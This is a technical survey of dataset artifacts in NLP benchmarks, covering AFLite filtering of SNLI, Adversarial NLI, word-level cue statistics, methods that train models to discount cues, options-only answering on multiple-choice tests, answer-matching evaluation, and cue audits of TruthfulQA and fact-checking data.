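WinoGrande used AFLite to filter newly collected sentences. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) applied it to SNLI and other existing datasets, and concluded that models' published scores might be inflated. Critics replied that a filter keeps an item because a particular model fails on it, and the model may fail because the item has no cue, is hard, or has the wrong label.

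### What AFLite approximates

Le Bras and colleagues began with an ideal version of the filter. Given an embedding of every item and a family of simple classifiers, it would find the subset of a dataset on which those classifiers do worst. They call the quantity to minimize the representation bias:

representation bias = average accuracy on held-out items, over random splits of the subset into a training part and a held-out part

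No computer could check every subset, since there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 items out of just 100. But the average can also be taken item by item:

representation bias = sum of the items' predictability scores ÷ number of items

AFLite already uses this score, the share of held-out predictions that are right, so deleting the highest-scoring items is a sensible way to lower the total. AFLite may still miss the best subset, because each deletion changes the scores of the remaining items.

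Le Bras and colleagues tested filtering on artificial data points arranged in concentric rings, which no straight line can separate. They gave 75% of the points extra numbers that revealed the right answer. In one version, the filter removed mostly these points. After filtering, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 74% to 52%, while that of a classifier able to separate the rings fell only from 90% to 83%.

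As with WinoGrande, however, the theory gives no way to tell whether an item is predictable because of a cue or because the model has learned the task.

### SNLI after filtering

For SNLI, the embeddings came from a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on a tenth of the training data. The strictest filter left 92,000 of about 550,000 training items. As a control, Le Bras and colleagues also trained models on 92,000 items drawn at random.

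| | Full SNLI | Random 92,000 training items | Filtered SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 57.0% |
| ESIM with ELMo | 88.7% | 86.0% | 51.9% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

Having less training data explains only about 4 points of RoBERTa's 30-point drop. RoBERTa's accuracy also fell from 90.3% to 66.2% on MultiNLI, and from 93.7% to 77.7% on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

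The filter did not remove all the cues in the hypotheses. After filtering, RoBERTa's retained share without the premise fell from 65% to 52% on SNLI and from 47% to 34% on MultiNLI. The 52% is probably too high, because filtered SNLI has many more neutral items than contradictions, so always answering "neutral" would score above the 33% that the formula subtracts.

People also scored 10 points lower on filtered SNLI. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may delete items that are easy for legitimate reasons. But people went from 4.5 points behind RoBERTa to 15 points ahead after filtering, so the remaining items were harder for the model than for people.

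### Training on what the filter leaves

Filtering can also improve the training data for a model that will be tested on an ordinary test set. Le Bras and colleagues kept 182,000 SNLI training items, trained RoBERTa on them, and tested it on the HANS pairs where the three word-overlap heuristics give the wrong answer.

| Training items | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
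| All 550,000 | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random 182,000 | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Filtered 182,000 | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

These are averages over five runs. The constituent scores varied widely between runs, but the 18-point gain on subsequence pairs is much larger than the variation in the subsequence scores. The filter uses no information about these heuristics, so this gain is the best evidence that it removes cues nobody has identified.

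The benefit was less general than the HANS results suggest. On seven other groups of diagnostic items, training on the filtered data changed accuracy by between −2.7 and +2.1 points compared with training on all the data. In a similar experiment with photographs, the best image classifier scored 10.4% on a set of unusually difficult pictures after training on a filtered 40% of the data. It scored 8.5% after training on a random 40% and 20.6% after training on all of it.

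### Testing every model on one model's errors

Better training data does not necessarily make a better test. Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. Both are right on 700, A alone is right on 100, B alone on another 100, and both are wrong on the last 100. If a dataset maker keeps only the 200 questions that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although both scored 80% on the full set.

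AFLite works less directly, but Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found the same effect with it in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each of 18 pre-trained models as the filter on SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense. They filtered only the test items and used the complete training sets to train the models they tested.

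Stronger filters generally made the tests harder for all models. But when a model and the filter came from the same pre-trained model, the model being tested usually fell several places in the ranking. None rose, and the exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at or near the bottom. RoBERTa was the filter for WinoGrande, so its score of 79.1% there may understate how well it compared with other models.

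The rankings also changed from one filter to another. With the strongest filter, a version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45% on MultiNLI, though most had scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. Phang and colleagues point out that some instability is expected when all the models score close to chance, because a few items can then change the order. On the two common-sense tests, where scores stayed well above chance, the stronger models still tended to rank higher.

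Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, add that such a test gives researchers a bad incentive. A new model can top the leaderboard by making different errors from the filter's model, even if it makes just as many overall. Its developers could try to achieve this by pre-training it on text that wasn't used to train the filter's model.

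### Disputed labels

A filter also concentrates a dataset's labeling errors. Suppose 200 of 10,000 items have the wrong label. A good model will be marked wrong on most of them, so a strict filter may keep them all. If it keeps 1,000 items in total, the share of wrong labels rises from 2% to 20%, and a perfect system can score only 80%.

Phang and colleagues found signs of this in SNLI and MultiNLI, where five people had labeled each validation item. The stronger the filter, the less the labelers agreed on the items it kept. They agreed strongly on the items it deleted in the first round. Phang and colleagues could not tell from the data whether the items the labelers disagreed on were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled.

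Le Bras and colleagues give examples of what the filter kept in SNLI. In one, the premise is "An older gentleman speaking at a podium" and the hypothesis is "A man giving a speech." The official label is neutral, but many readers would call it entailment. Bowman and Dahl's example of a legitimate dispute is whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich".

Phang and colleagues think disputed items could still be useful if a model had to predict how people's answers split, instead of matching the majority. They also suggest combining several models into one filter. This might make the filter less unfair to any one model, but it would not solve the problem of disputed labels, which appeared with all the filters.

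### What a sound benchmark needs

Samuel Bowman, who had led the work on SNLI, also took part in the study by Phang and colleagues. Bowman and Dahl agree that standard benchmarks are broken, but they argue that collecting items on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They set four requirements:

- A higher score should mean that a system is better at the task. The items must cover the full range of language involved, with so few artifacts that no system can approach human scores without the skills being tested.
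- The labels should be correct, and the scoring should allow for real ambiguity.
- The test should be large enough to detect small improvements. A rise from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as one from 80% to 81%, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many items.
- The test should not reward harmful social biases.

Filtering helps with part of the first requirement by removing artifacts. But it can also reduce coverage, because it may delete every item that depends on a skill the filter's model has mastered. A later model that lacks the skill would then not score any lower for it. Filtering can also help with the third requirement, since a harder test needs fewer items to separate good systems if the labels are reliable.

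Bowman and Dahl's alternative is expensive. By their optimistic estimate, 500,000 NLI items with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million. They also admit they know of no simple way to check whether a benchmark meets the first requirement. They would accept contests in which people try to fool several systems, as long as researchers also use conventional tests.

### People writing against a live model

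For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie and colleagues asked workers to write items that would fool a model. Each worker saw a short passage and a target label, wrote a hypothesis to fit, and immediately saw the probability the model gave to each label. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones. If the model was wrong, the worker explained why it might have failed, and two other people checked the label, with a third settling any disagreement.

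One passage described a goose running onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The worker's hypothesis was that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model labeled it "neutral".

After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new items and used it for the next one.

| Round | Model to fool | Passages | Model disagreed with writer | Confirmed errors |
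|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 29.7% | 18.3% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | Wikipedia | 16.6% | 8.1% |
| 3 | RoBERTa, with round 2 data | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to articles | 17.5% | 8.6% |

In rounds 2 and 3, the program picked one of several versions of RoBERTa at random for each attempt, so the workers could not simply exploit the quirks of a single version.

Checking matters because only about half of the model's apparent errors in the later rounds were confirmed (last two columns). The development and test sets contain only confirmed errors, and an expert who reviewed 500 development items per round found problems with just 3% to 4% of them. AFLite has no step for confirming errors.

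The first scores came from models trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, a fact-checking dataset called FEVER, and all three new rounds.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% | 90.4% | 86.0% |
| XLNet | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 91.8% | 89.6% |
| RoBERTa | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% | 91.0% |

RoBERTa beat XLNet, another pre-trained model from 2019, on both older datasets and on round 1. It lost to XLNet on rounds 2 and 3, where the workers had been trying to fool RoBERTa. Phang and colleagues later trained a range of models on SNLI and MultiNLI alone. Most of them scored about 33% on rounds 2 and 3, which is chance, but RoBERTa scored clearly below that.

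The writers largely avoided the old cues. A hypothesis-only RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored between 29% and 33% on the three rounds. When its training data included the new items, it scored 49.7% on round 1 and 46.3% on round 2, so the new hypotheses had cues of their own, though weaker ones.

### Is "not" a spurious cue?

Both sides of the dispute assume that some correlations in a dataset are spurious, but they need a way to tell which. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a very strict rule. In a test of language understanding, they argue, no single word should predict the label, because the rest of the text can always change what the word contributes:

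p(label given word) = 1 ÷ number of labels

By this rule, exactly a third of NLI hypotheses containing "not" should be contradictions. They accept that "amazing" really is more common in favorable film reviews, and that a program for sorting reviews should use this correlation. But they think a test of understanding should not reward a program for using it.

They model the writers' habits as a form of rejection. Take a two-label version of NLI, in which a hypothesis either contradicts the premise or does not. Imagine that a writer thinks of 200 hypotheses with "not", half of them contradictions. The writer keeps all the contradictions but rejects a share *r* of the others. The proportion of contradictions among the hypotheses that remain is:

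p(contradiction given "not") = 100 ÷ (100 + 100 × (1 − r)) = 1 ÷ (2 − r)

If the writer rejects three quarters of the others, 80% of the remaining hypotheses with "not" are contradictions.

To find such words in a real dataset, Gardner and colleagues use a standard statistical test:

z = (observed share − expected share) ÷ √(expected share × (1 − expected share) ÷ number of occurrences)

With three labels, the expected share of each is one third. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so some will look suspicious by chance. The threshold is therefore strict, at a z of about 5. The counts below are invented.

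| Word | Occurrences | Share with its most common label | z | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 200 | 80% | 14.0 | yes |
| zebra | 3 | 100% | 2.4 | no |
| to | 10,000 | 36% | 5.7 | yes |

Unlike PMI, the test doesn't need smoothing to avoid flagging "zebra". It also flags "to", which is only slightly associated with one label but occurs very often. In the real SNLI, "to" and "for" had the highest z values for the neutral label. The test found far more words than the earlier studies had listed.

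But a high z does not mean that a word is useful to a model. In the invented example, guessing the label from "to" would be right only 36% of the time, and in a large enough dataset almost any imbalance becomes statistically significant. Gardner and colleagues therefore checked how a model fine-tuned on SNLI responds to single words. On average, the model gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when the input was one of the 50 words with the highest z for that label than when it was one of the 50 with the lowest. They warn that a one-word input is unnatural and may not show how the model treats the word in a sentence.

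SNLI items that another method had picked out as "ambiguous" for a model broke Gardner and colleagues' rule much less often than a random sample of the same size. But they find it unsatisfying to filter out whole items because of one word. A filter could remove almost every item containing "nobody", for example, because that word nearly always signals contradiction in SNLI.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows that a word's power to predict a label differs from its effect on the label. If reviewers happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a good review, but replacing it with "sushi" does not change whether "the pizza was delicious" is favorable. A negation can affect the label without predicting it. Suppose four reviews are equally common, with "is delicious" and "isn't disappointing" favorable, and "isn't delicious" and "is disappointing" unfavorable. The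 word "isn't" then occurs equally often with both labels, so it does not predict the label, but adding or removing the negation always reverses the meaning.

This balance requires negated sentences to be as common as plain ones, which they rarely are in real text. Most words will therefore break Gardner and colleagues' rule even when the writers have no bad habits. Eisenstein recommends concentrating on words like "pizza", which predict the label without affecting it, and argues that finding them takes knowledge of the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) draws a similar distinction and argues that words like "not", which do affect the label, are the more common kind in language tasks.

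The word "not" is a strong cue in NLI data, but it is a poor candidate for removal because a model has to notice it to understand the sentence. The artifact is how often "not" appears in examples labeled as contradictions. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes this pattern as a feature of crowdsourced data that is absent from text produced under more natural conditions.

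### Can a dataset be balanced?

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object to the whole effort to balance cues across labels. Their example is a training set of four short reviews:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Every word occurs once with each label, so the set satisfies Gardner and colleagues' rule. A model can still memorize the pair "very good" as positive and then get "not very good" wrong. To prevent this, the dataset maker would have to balance pairs of words too. But then "not good" would be positive as often as negative, and the model could learn nothing. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all information about the labels.

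This shows only that the two extremes fail. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate level of balancing would be useful, and they accept that balancing removes some cues and can help models generalize.

They also think full balance would be undesirable, because people rely on defaults when the context is incomplete. Without further information, a model should be able to assume that a statue that doesn't fit into a suitcase is probably too large. This is a stronger objection to balancing the training data than to balancing a test, because a model can learn such defaults from ordinary text and still be tested on examples where they are not enough.

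They recommend training data with more negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and models that can decline to answer, rather than more balancing. When they gave a RoBERTa model the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", the model answered "positive" with 99.99% confidence, although the sentence could be praise or complaint. They also suggest giving models only a few examples of a task, so that the models have less chance to learn the habits of the people who wrote them.

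### Training a model to discount a cue

Another approach leaves the dataset alone and changes how the model learns from it. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, argue that the fault lies in the relation between a word and the label, not in the word. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a cue-only model on input that is too little to solve the task, such as the hypothesis alone, and then freeze it.
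2. Train the main model on whole items, but score its predictions only after combining them with those of the cue-only model.
3. Discard the cue-only model and use the main model alone.

To combine the two, the program multiplies their probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to 1:

combined(label) = cue-only(label) × main(label) ÷ sum of the same product over all labels

Suppose that of ten training hypotheses containing "not", eight are contradictions, one is entailed and one is neutral. The cue-only model has learned to give each of them an 80% probability of contradiction and 10% for each of the other labels. The main model starts by giving each label a probability of one third, so the combined probability of contradiction is also 80%.

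In training, each item moves the model's score for contradiction up or down by the difference between the right value (1 for a contradiction, 0 otherwise) and the predicted probability. The eight contradictions each raise the score by 0.2 and the other two items each lower it by 0.8, so the increases and decreases both total 1.6 and cancel. The main model therefore learns no general preference for contradiction when "not" appears. In ordinary training, the increases would total 5.3 and the decreases 0.7. The main model can still learn how "not" combines with the premise, because the cue-only model cannot predict that.

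He et al. trained BERT on MultiNLI with three cue-only models. They also tried deleting the training items that a cue-only model got right. The HANS columns give F1 scores for the pairs that are not entailed. F1 is high only if a model finds most of these pairs and is usually right when it answers "not entailed".

| Method | MultiNLI accuracy | HANS, overlap / subsequence / constituent |
|---|---|---|
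| Ordinary training | 84.5% | 7.8 / 0.4 / 11.9 |
| Discounting the hypothesis alone | 84.3% | 79.8 / 23.7 / 40.8 |
| Discounting unordered words from both sentences | 82.1% | 75.2 / 29.5 / 40.3 |
| Discounting hand-picked features, such as shared words | 81.7% | 70.9 / 41.2 / 61.0 |
| Deleting items solved by the hypothesis alone | 65.5% | 46.0 / 36.6 / 72.2 |

Discounting lowered BERT's MultiNLI score by at most about 3 points, while deletion lowered it by 19. When He and colleagues deleted the items solvable from the hand-picked features, BERT scored only 51.7% on MultiNLI and labeled nearly every HANS pair "not entailed". It had apparently learned the reverse of the old shortcut, much as Gururangan and colleagues had warned.

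Chance probably explains some of the improvement on HANS, since identically trained BERT models vary widely on it. But none of the models in McCoy and colleagues' hundred runs got more than 24% of the non-entailed subsequence or constituent pairs right. An accuracy of 24% limits F1 to 39, while the hand-picked features led to F1 scores of 41 and 61.

The same treatment lowered accuracy more in weaker models. Discounting the hand-picked features reduced ESIM's accuracy on MultiNLI from 78.1% to 68.9%, and that of a simpler network that ignores word order from 72.2% to 58.8%. The cue-only model already handles many of the easy items, so the main model has less to learn from, and a weak model may find little else it can use.

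Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) independently developed the same method in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. In one experiment, they added a marker to each MultiNLI hypothesis. The marker matched the correct label 80% of the time in training but was random in the test. An ordinary model scored 69.4% on the test, a model trained to discount the marker scored 76.3%, and a model trained with random markers scored 78.9%. The method recovered most of the lost accuracy in a case where the researchers knew exactly what the cue was.

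The gains were smaller with real cues. Discounting shared words raised BERT's overall accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 67.9% but lowered it on MultiNLI from 84.2% to 83.0%. A simpler method did better on both, with 69.2% and 83.5%. It trains the main model alone but weights each item by 1 minus the cue-only model's probability for the right label. Clark and colleagues also tried a method in which the main model learns how much weight to give the cue-only model's prediction on each item. For the version that did best on several other tasks, they tuned a setting on the test data, so its results are probably somewhat too favorable.

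Discounting did little to stop negation from misleading BERT. A test used by He and colleagues adds the irrelevant phrase "false is not true" to MultiNLI items, which leaves the right answers unchanged. BERT's F1 score on entailed items was 2.4 after ordinary training, 7.3 after discounting the hypothesis alone, and 17.9 after discounting with the best of the three cue-only models. Even then, BERT failed to recognize most of the entailed items, though the oddness of the phrase may have confused it as well as the negation.

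## Multiple-choice questions answered without the question, 2020 to 2026

The methods for discounting a cue are all designed for models trained on a dataset's own examples. Since GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers have increasingly prompted language models instead. The model is given a few worked examples, or none, followed by the test question, and its weights don't change. A handful of examples is too few to teach it that a certain phrase nearly always goes with a certain label, so prompting removes the main way models learned a dataset's cues. But prompted models still often choose the right option in a multiple-choice test without seeing the question.

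### Prompts with only the options

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested four open language models, the largest being Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. They used three benchmarks with four options per question: ARC (science questions), MMLU and HellaSwag. The prompts contained 5 to 25 worked examples, each giving the options and the letter of the right one but not the question.

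In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model beat the baseline of always picking the most common answer letter. The largest margin was about 33 points, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5%. Larger versions of Llama 2 also did better than smaller ones.

### Memory, comparison, or a guess at the question

Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations. The first was that the models had memorized the test. To check this, they restored the question and made the options useless by replacing all four with the right answer, leaving them blank or omitting them. Only a model that had memorized the right letter could do well, and none clearly did. But a model might have memorized the wording of an answer without its letter, which would help it when given only the options. Checking for this would require other methods of detecting contamination.

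Another possibility was that the models compared the options with each other, for example by picking the only even number among three odd ones. Balepur and colleagues therefore showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was true or false. They converted the answers into a score for each question:

score = 1 ÷ number of options marked true, if the right one is among them

The score is 0 if the model marks only wrong options as true, and 0.25 if it marks none. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse when they judged one option at a time than when they saw all the options together, which suggests that they compared the options. The evidence is not strong, because a true-or-false answer doesn't show whether the model is barely convinced by an option or certain of it. On HellaSwag, two of the three models in this comparison did better with one option at a time.

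The last explanation was that the models worked out the question from the options. Balepur and colleagues had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. One original ARC question described logging companies that don't replant trees and asked how this might affect people who need boards. From the options, a model wrote a question about what happens when demand for lumber is high and the supply of trees is low.

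They checked 100 of the questions that Llama 2 wrote for ARC. Of these, 28 had the same meaning as the original question, 57 were different questions that at least one option could answer, and 15 had no answer among the options. A person who answered the 28 matching questions always chose the official answer. On the 57 different questions, the person scored 29%, barely above chance, so nearly all the benefit came from recovering the original question.

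Reconstructing a question from its possible answers takes knowledge and inference, so an options-only score above chance can't be attributed entirely to annotation artifacts. But the test is supposed to measure a different skill, answering the question that was asked. It is unclear how often the models reconstructed questions unprompted. The questions they got right from the options alone overlapped only moderately with those they got right by writing a question first.

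### What training on the options adds

A prompted model can use only what it already has, such as facts about the world or a general sense of how people write tests. A trained model can also learn habits peculiar to one dataset. Balepur and colleagues trained T5-Large, an older and smaller model, on options alone. On HellaSwag it reached 72.1%, well above Llama 2's 58.5%. On ARC it stayed close to the baseline, although prompted models had beaten it. HellaSwag therefore contains strong cues that a model can learn from its training set, while success on ARC seems to depend more on knowledge from pre-training. (T5's failure on ARC could also mean that it had too little data to learn the cues.)

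Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, did the same with a stronger model, Qwen3-4B, on more recent tests. They trained it on each test's training set, or on half of the test questions if there was no training set, and then scored it on questions it had not seen.

| Test | Chance | Trained on options alone | Share of the gap between chance and 100% |
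|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag (corrected HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| TruthfulQA-v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (advanced academic questions) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |

On MMLU-Pro, the same model scored 23% when Chandak and colleagues gave it only the answer options and no training, 13 points above chance. Training it on other items in the dataset added another 18 points.

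Filtering out the cues that untrained models use may not be enough to repair a test. GoldenSwag's filter targeted those cues, but a trained model could still pick the right ending 93% of the time.

Options written by language models seem to make questions easier to answer from the options alone. On an imitation of MMLU written entirely by a language model, the options-only score was 61%, compared with 39% on MMLU itself. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to increase the number of options from four to ten, and the cues in some of its questions are easy to see. In one question about the entropy of a gas, nine options are given in joules per kelvin and the right one is a bare "0". In another, about bacterial cells, the right option lists far more cell parts than any other.

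Stylistic cues explain only part of the results in the table. One TruthfulQA question is about what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The true answer is that they pass through your digestive system, and the false one is that watermelons grow in your stomach. A reader can choose between them without seeing the question. The 83% on TruthfulQA-v2 therefore reflects both the style of the answers and knowledge of which statements are true.

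Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, asked whether leaderboard rankings reflect models' ability to answer without the question. Chandak and colleagues cite this paper as support for the point that a model that can answer from the choices alone doesn't necessarily do so when it can also read the question.

### Grading free answers

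Chandak and colleagues propose leaving out the options, so that the model being tested reads only the question and writes its own answer. A second model, the matcher, then checks whether this answer means the same thing as a reference answer. The matcher doesn't need to be able to solve the problem, unlike a model that judges an answer without a reference.

They measured how well each grading method agreed with a trusted one, using Scott's π:

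π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two graders each mark 70% of answers as correct and agree on 90% of all answers. They would agree on 58% by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so π is (0.90 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.76.

A rule-based program can reliably check free-form answers to hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. The table shows how well other methods agreed with the program.

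| Grading method | π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 with the reference answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

A 1.7-billion-parameter model given the reference answer graded much better than a 671-billion-parameter model without it. In about 85% of the errors from multiple choice, the model being tested picked the right option but could not produce the answer unaided.

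Models may score higher with answer options for reasons other than cues in the options. They can also work backward from each candidate, or try again if their own result isn't listed. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* (2026) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without the options, and found that models built for reasoning are especially good at exploiting them. The drop in score when the options are removed therefore measures all the help they provide, and artifacts are only part of that help.

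On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, that drop was more than 20 points, and the best model Chandak and colleagues tested scored about 60%. Several of OpenAI's GPT models moved up in the rankings, while some open models fell sharply.

### Six features of a true answer

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025), the pen name of Alex Turner, reported work with Mark Kurzeja showing that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. One trick was to pick the odd one out. Another was to reject options that paraphrased each other, since only one option could be right. TruthfulQA's makers responded with a version that has one true and one false answer per question. Qwen3-4B later scored 83% on that version.

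Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, audited this newer version with features that say nothing about whether a statement is true:

- whether the answer opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges, with words such as "probably"
- how many words it has
- the average length of its words
- how varied its vocabulary is

A logistic regression on these six features labeled 68.9% of single answers correctly, where chance is 50%. Its AUC, the probability that it rates a random true answer above a random false one, was 0.715. Most of the signal came from negation. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. The word "nothing" occurs in 61 true answers and no false ones.

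Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly legitimate, because the correct reply to a question about a misconception is often "no". They object that a general test of truthfulness shouldn't reveal so much through its wording.

The audit also applied the same features to 13 other benchmarks. HaluEval QA, which tests whether models can spot made-up answers, had an AUC of 0.973, mainly because its false answers averaged 11.2 words and its true ones 2.3. The problem spread to another benchmark, HaluBench, which took 10,000 of its 14,900 items from HaluEval QA. A dataset can also pass this audit and still contain many cues. SNLI's AUC was only 0.591, though a simple word-based classifier can correctly label two thirds of its hypotheses.

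To repair TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues removed pairs of answers without rewriting any:

1. Score each pair by how much it adds to the overall pattern.
2. Remove the pair with the highest score, refit the classifier, and repeat until the AUC is no higher than 0.53.
3. Put back any removed pair that doesn't raise the AUC above 0.53.

pair score = sum of (classifier's weight × difference between the two answers), over the features where the pair leans the same way as the whole dataset

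Suppose, for example, that true answers usually have more negations and more words than false ones. In one pair, the true answer is 2 units higher on negation, which has a weight of 0.8, but it is shorter than the false answer. The pair scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and the difference in length adds nothing because it goes against the usual pattern.

The new method kept 476 of the 790 pairs, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2%. Cutting the set to the same size with AFLite left an AUC of 0.603, compared with 0.528 for the new method. This comparison favors the new method because that method removed pairs using the same features that the AUC measures.

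Namjoo and colleagues compared the rankings, rather than the scores, of 14 open language models on the full and repaired tests. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.915. Removing pairs at random gave an average correlation of 0.961, and 8% of the random subsets had a lower correlation than the repaired test. The repair therefore changed the rankings little more than random deletion might have. This comparison doesn't measure how much the cues had inflated the scores, because all the models might have benefited about equally.

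The repair had a clearer effect on models trained on the data. The researchers built 131 new pairs in which the false answer has the style of a true one. In one pair, about whether juice cleanses can detox your body, the true answer is "Healthy organs eliminate toxins continuously without special diets." The false one is longer, hedges, and begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". A classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B scored 26.7% on these pairs after training on the full TruthfulQA, 24.2% after training on a random 476 pairs, and 45.0% after training on the repaired set. Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly on these pairs, and none changed significantly on pairs with ordinary wording.

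### Evidence that only looks insufficient

In fact-checking tests, the cue can be in the evidence. A system reads a claim and a passage, then decides whether the passage supports the claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information. For the last kind of item, dataset makers have to find or create passages that don't settle the claim. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) studied how the choice of passage affects what a model learns.

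In an invented example, the claim is that a drug lowers blood pressure. The dataset maker could pair it with the placeholder "no evidence available", a passage about bird migration, or a study of the drug's effect on heart rate. The correct label for all three is "not enough information", but only the heart-rate study requires the model to understand what is missing.

Qiu and colleagues kept the claims and labels of SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and changed only these passages. They trained three BERT-style models five times each with placeholders. Every run scored an F1 of 1.000 on test items with placeholders and 0.000 on items with related but insufficient passages. One of the models did only slightly better when trained on unrelated passages. It recognized 22% of the related but insufficient passages in a set of 54 that people had checked, and labeled most of the others as support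 for the claim.

They then compared prompting with fine-tuning in a single language model, Qwen2.5-7B.

| How Qwen2.5-7B learned the task | F1 on placeholder items | Hard items recognized (of 54) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 0.847 | 96% |
| Fine-tuned with placeholders | 1.000 | 1% |
| Fine-tuned with related passages | 0.920 | 90% |
| Fine-tuned with all five kinds of passage | 0.955 | 86% |

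The fine-tuned figures are averages over five runs. The model learned the shortcut from the fine-tuning data. Its 96% when prompted somewhat overstates its ability, since it answered "not enough information" for 45% of all test items, when that was the correct answer for only 34%. But that bias can't explain the drop to 1%.

### Audits by AI agents

Checking every item by hand is slow, so researchers have started to use AI agents. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent looked for unclear instructions, software environments that didn't match the task, and faulty grading, including wrong official answers. It reported a major problem in 25.7% of the tasks, and the rate ranged from 13% in mathematics to 42% in safety.

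People who reviewed 56 of the major findings fully agreed with 73% of them and at least partly agreed with 91%. To see what the agent missed, Wang and colleagues compared its findings with 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had fixed independently. An earlier version of Claude had found 14 of the 21 problems, or 17 counting partial matches.

Removing flagged tasks raised average scores by nearly 10% on both Terminal-Bench 2 and SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. So faulty tasks can make models look less capable than they are, whereas cues make them look more capable.

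The agent examined each task separately, so it could find wrong official answers but not cues that recur across a dataset, such as the negations in TruthfulQA.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Main cost | Errors it can introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Free answers with a matcher | Loss of questions that need their options | Accepting vague answers, rejecting valid alternatives |
| Removing pairs that fit a pattern | Loss of items | Uneven coverage, cues outside the chosen features |
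| People checking harder evidence | Expert time | Small samples, disputed labels |
| Audits by AI agents | Running an agent on every task | False alarms, missed problems |

Across 17 models, Chandak and colleagues found that grading free-form answers by answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, even with a large matcher, because models write longer responses when given options. But more than half of the questions were unusable without their options because they were too vague or had several correct answers. Removing them left fewer questions on law, psychology and history. The researchers did not test whether a model could fool the matcher, for example by listing several answers at once. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that readers would be suspicious of a model that does well only with the matcher.

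Removing pairs takes very little computation and adds no new text that could contain mistakes, but it changes what the test covers. TruthfulQA, for example, kept 78 of its 100 pairs on general misconceptions, 3 of 16 on nutrition and 1 of 10 on politics.

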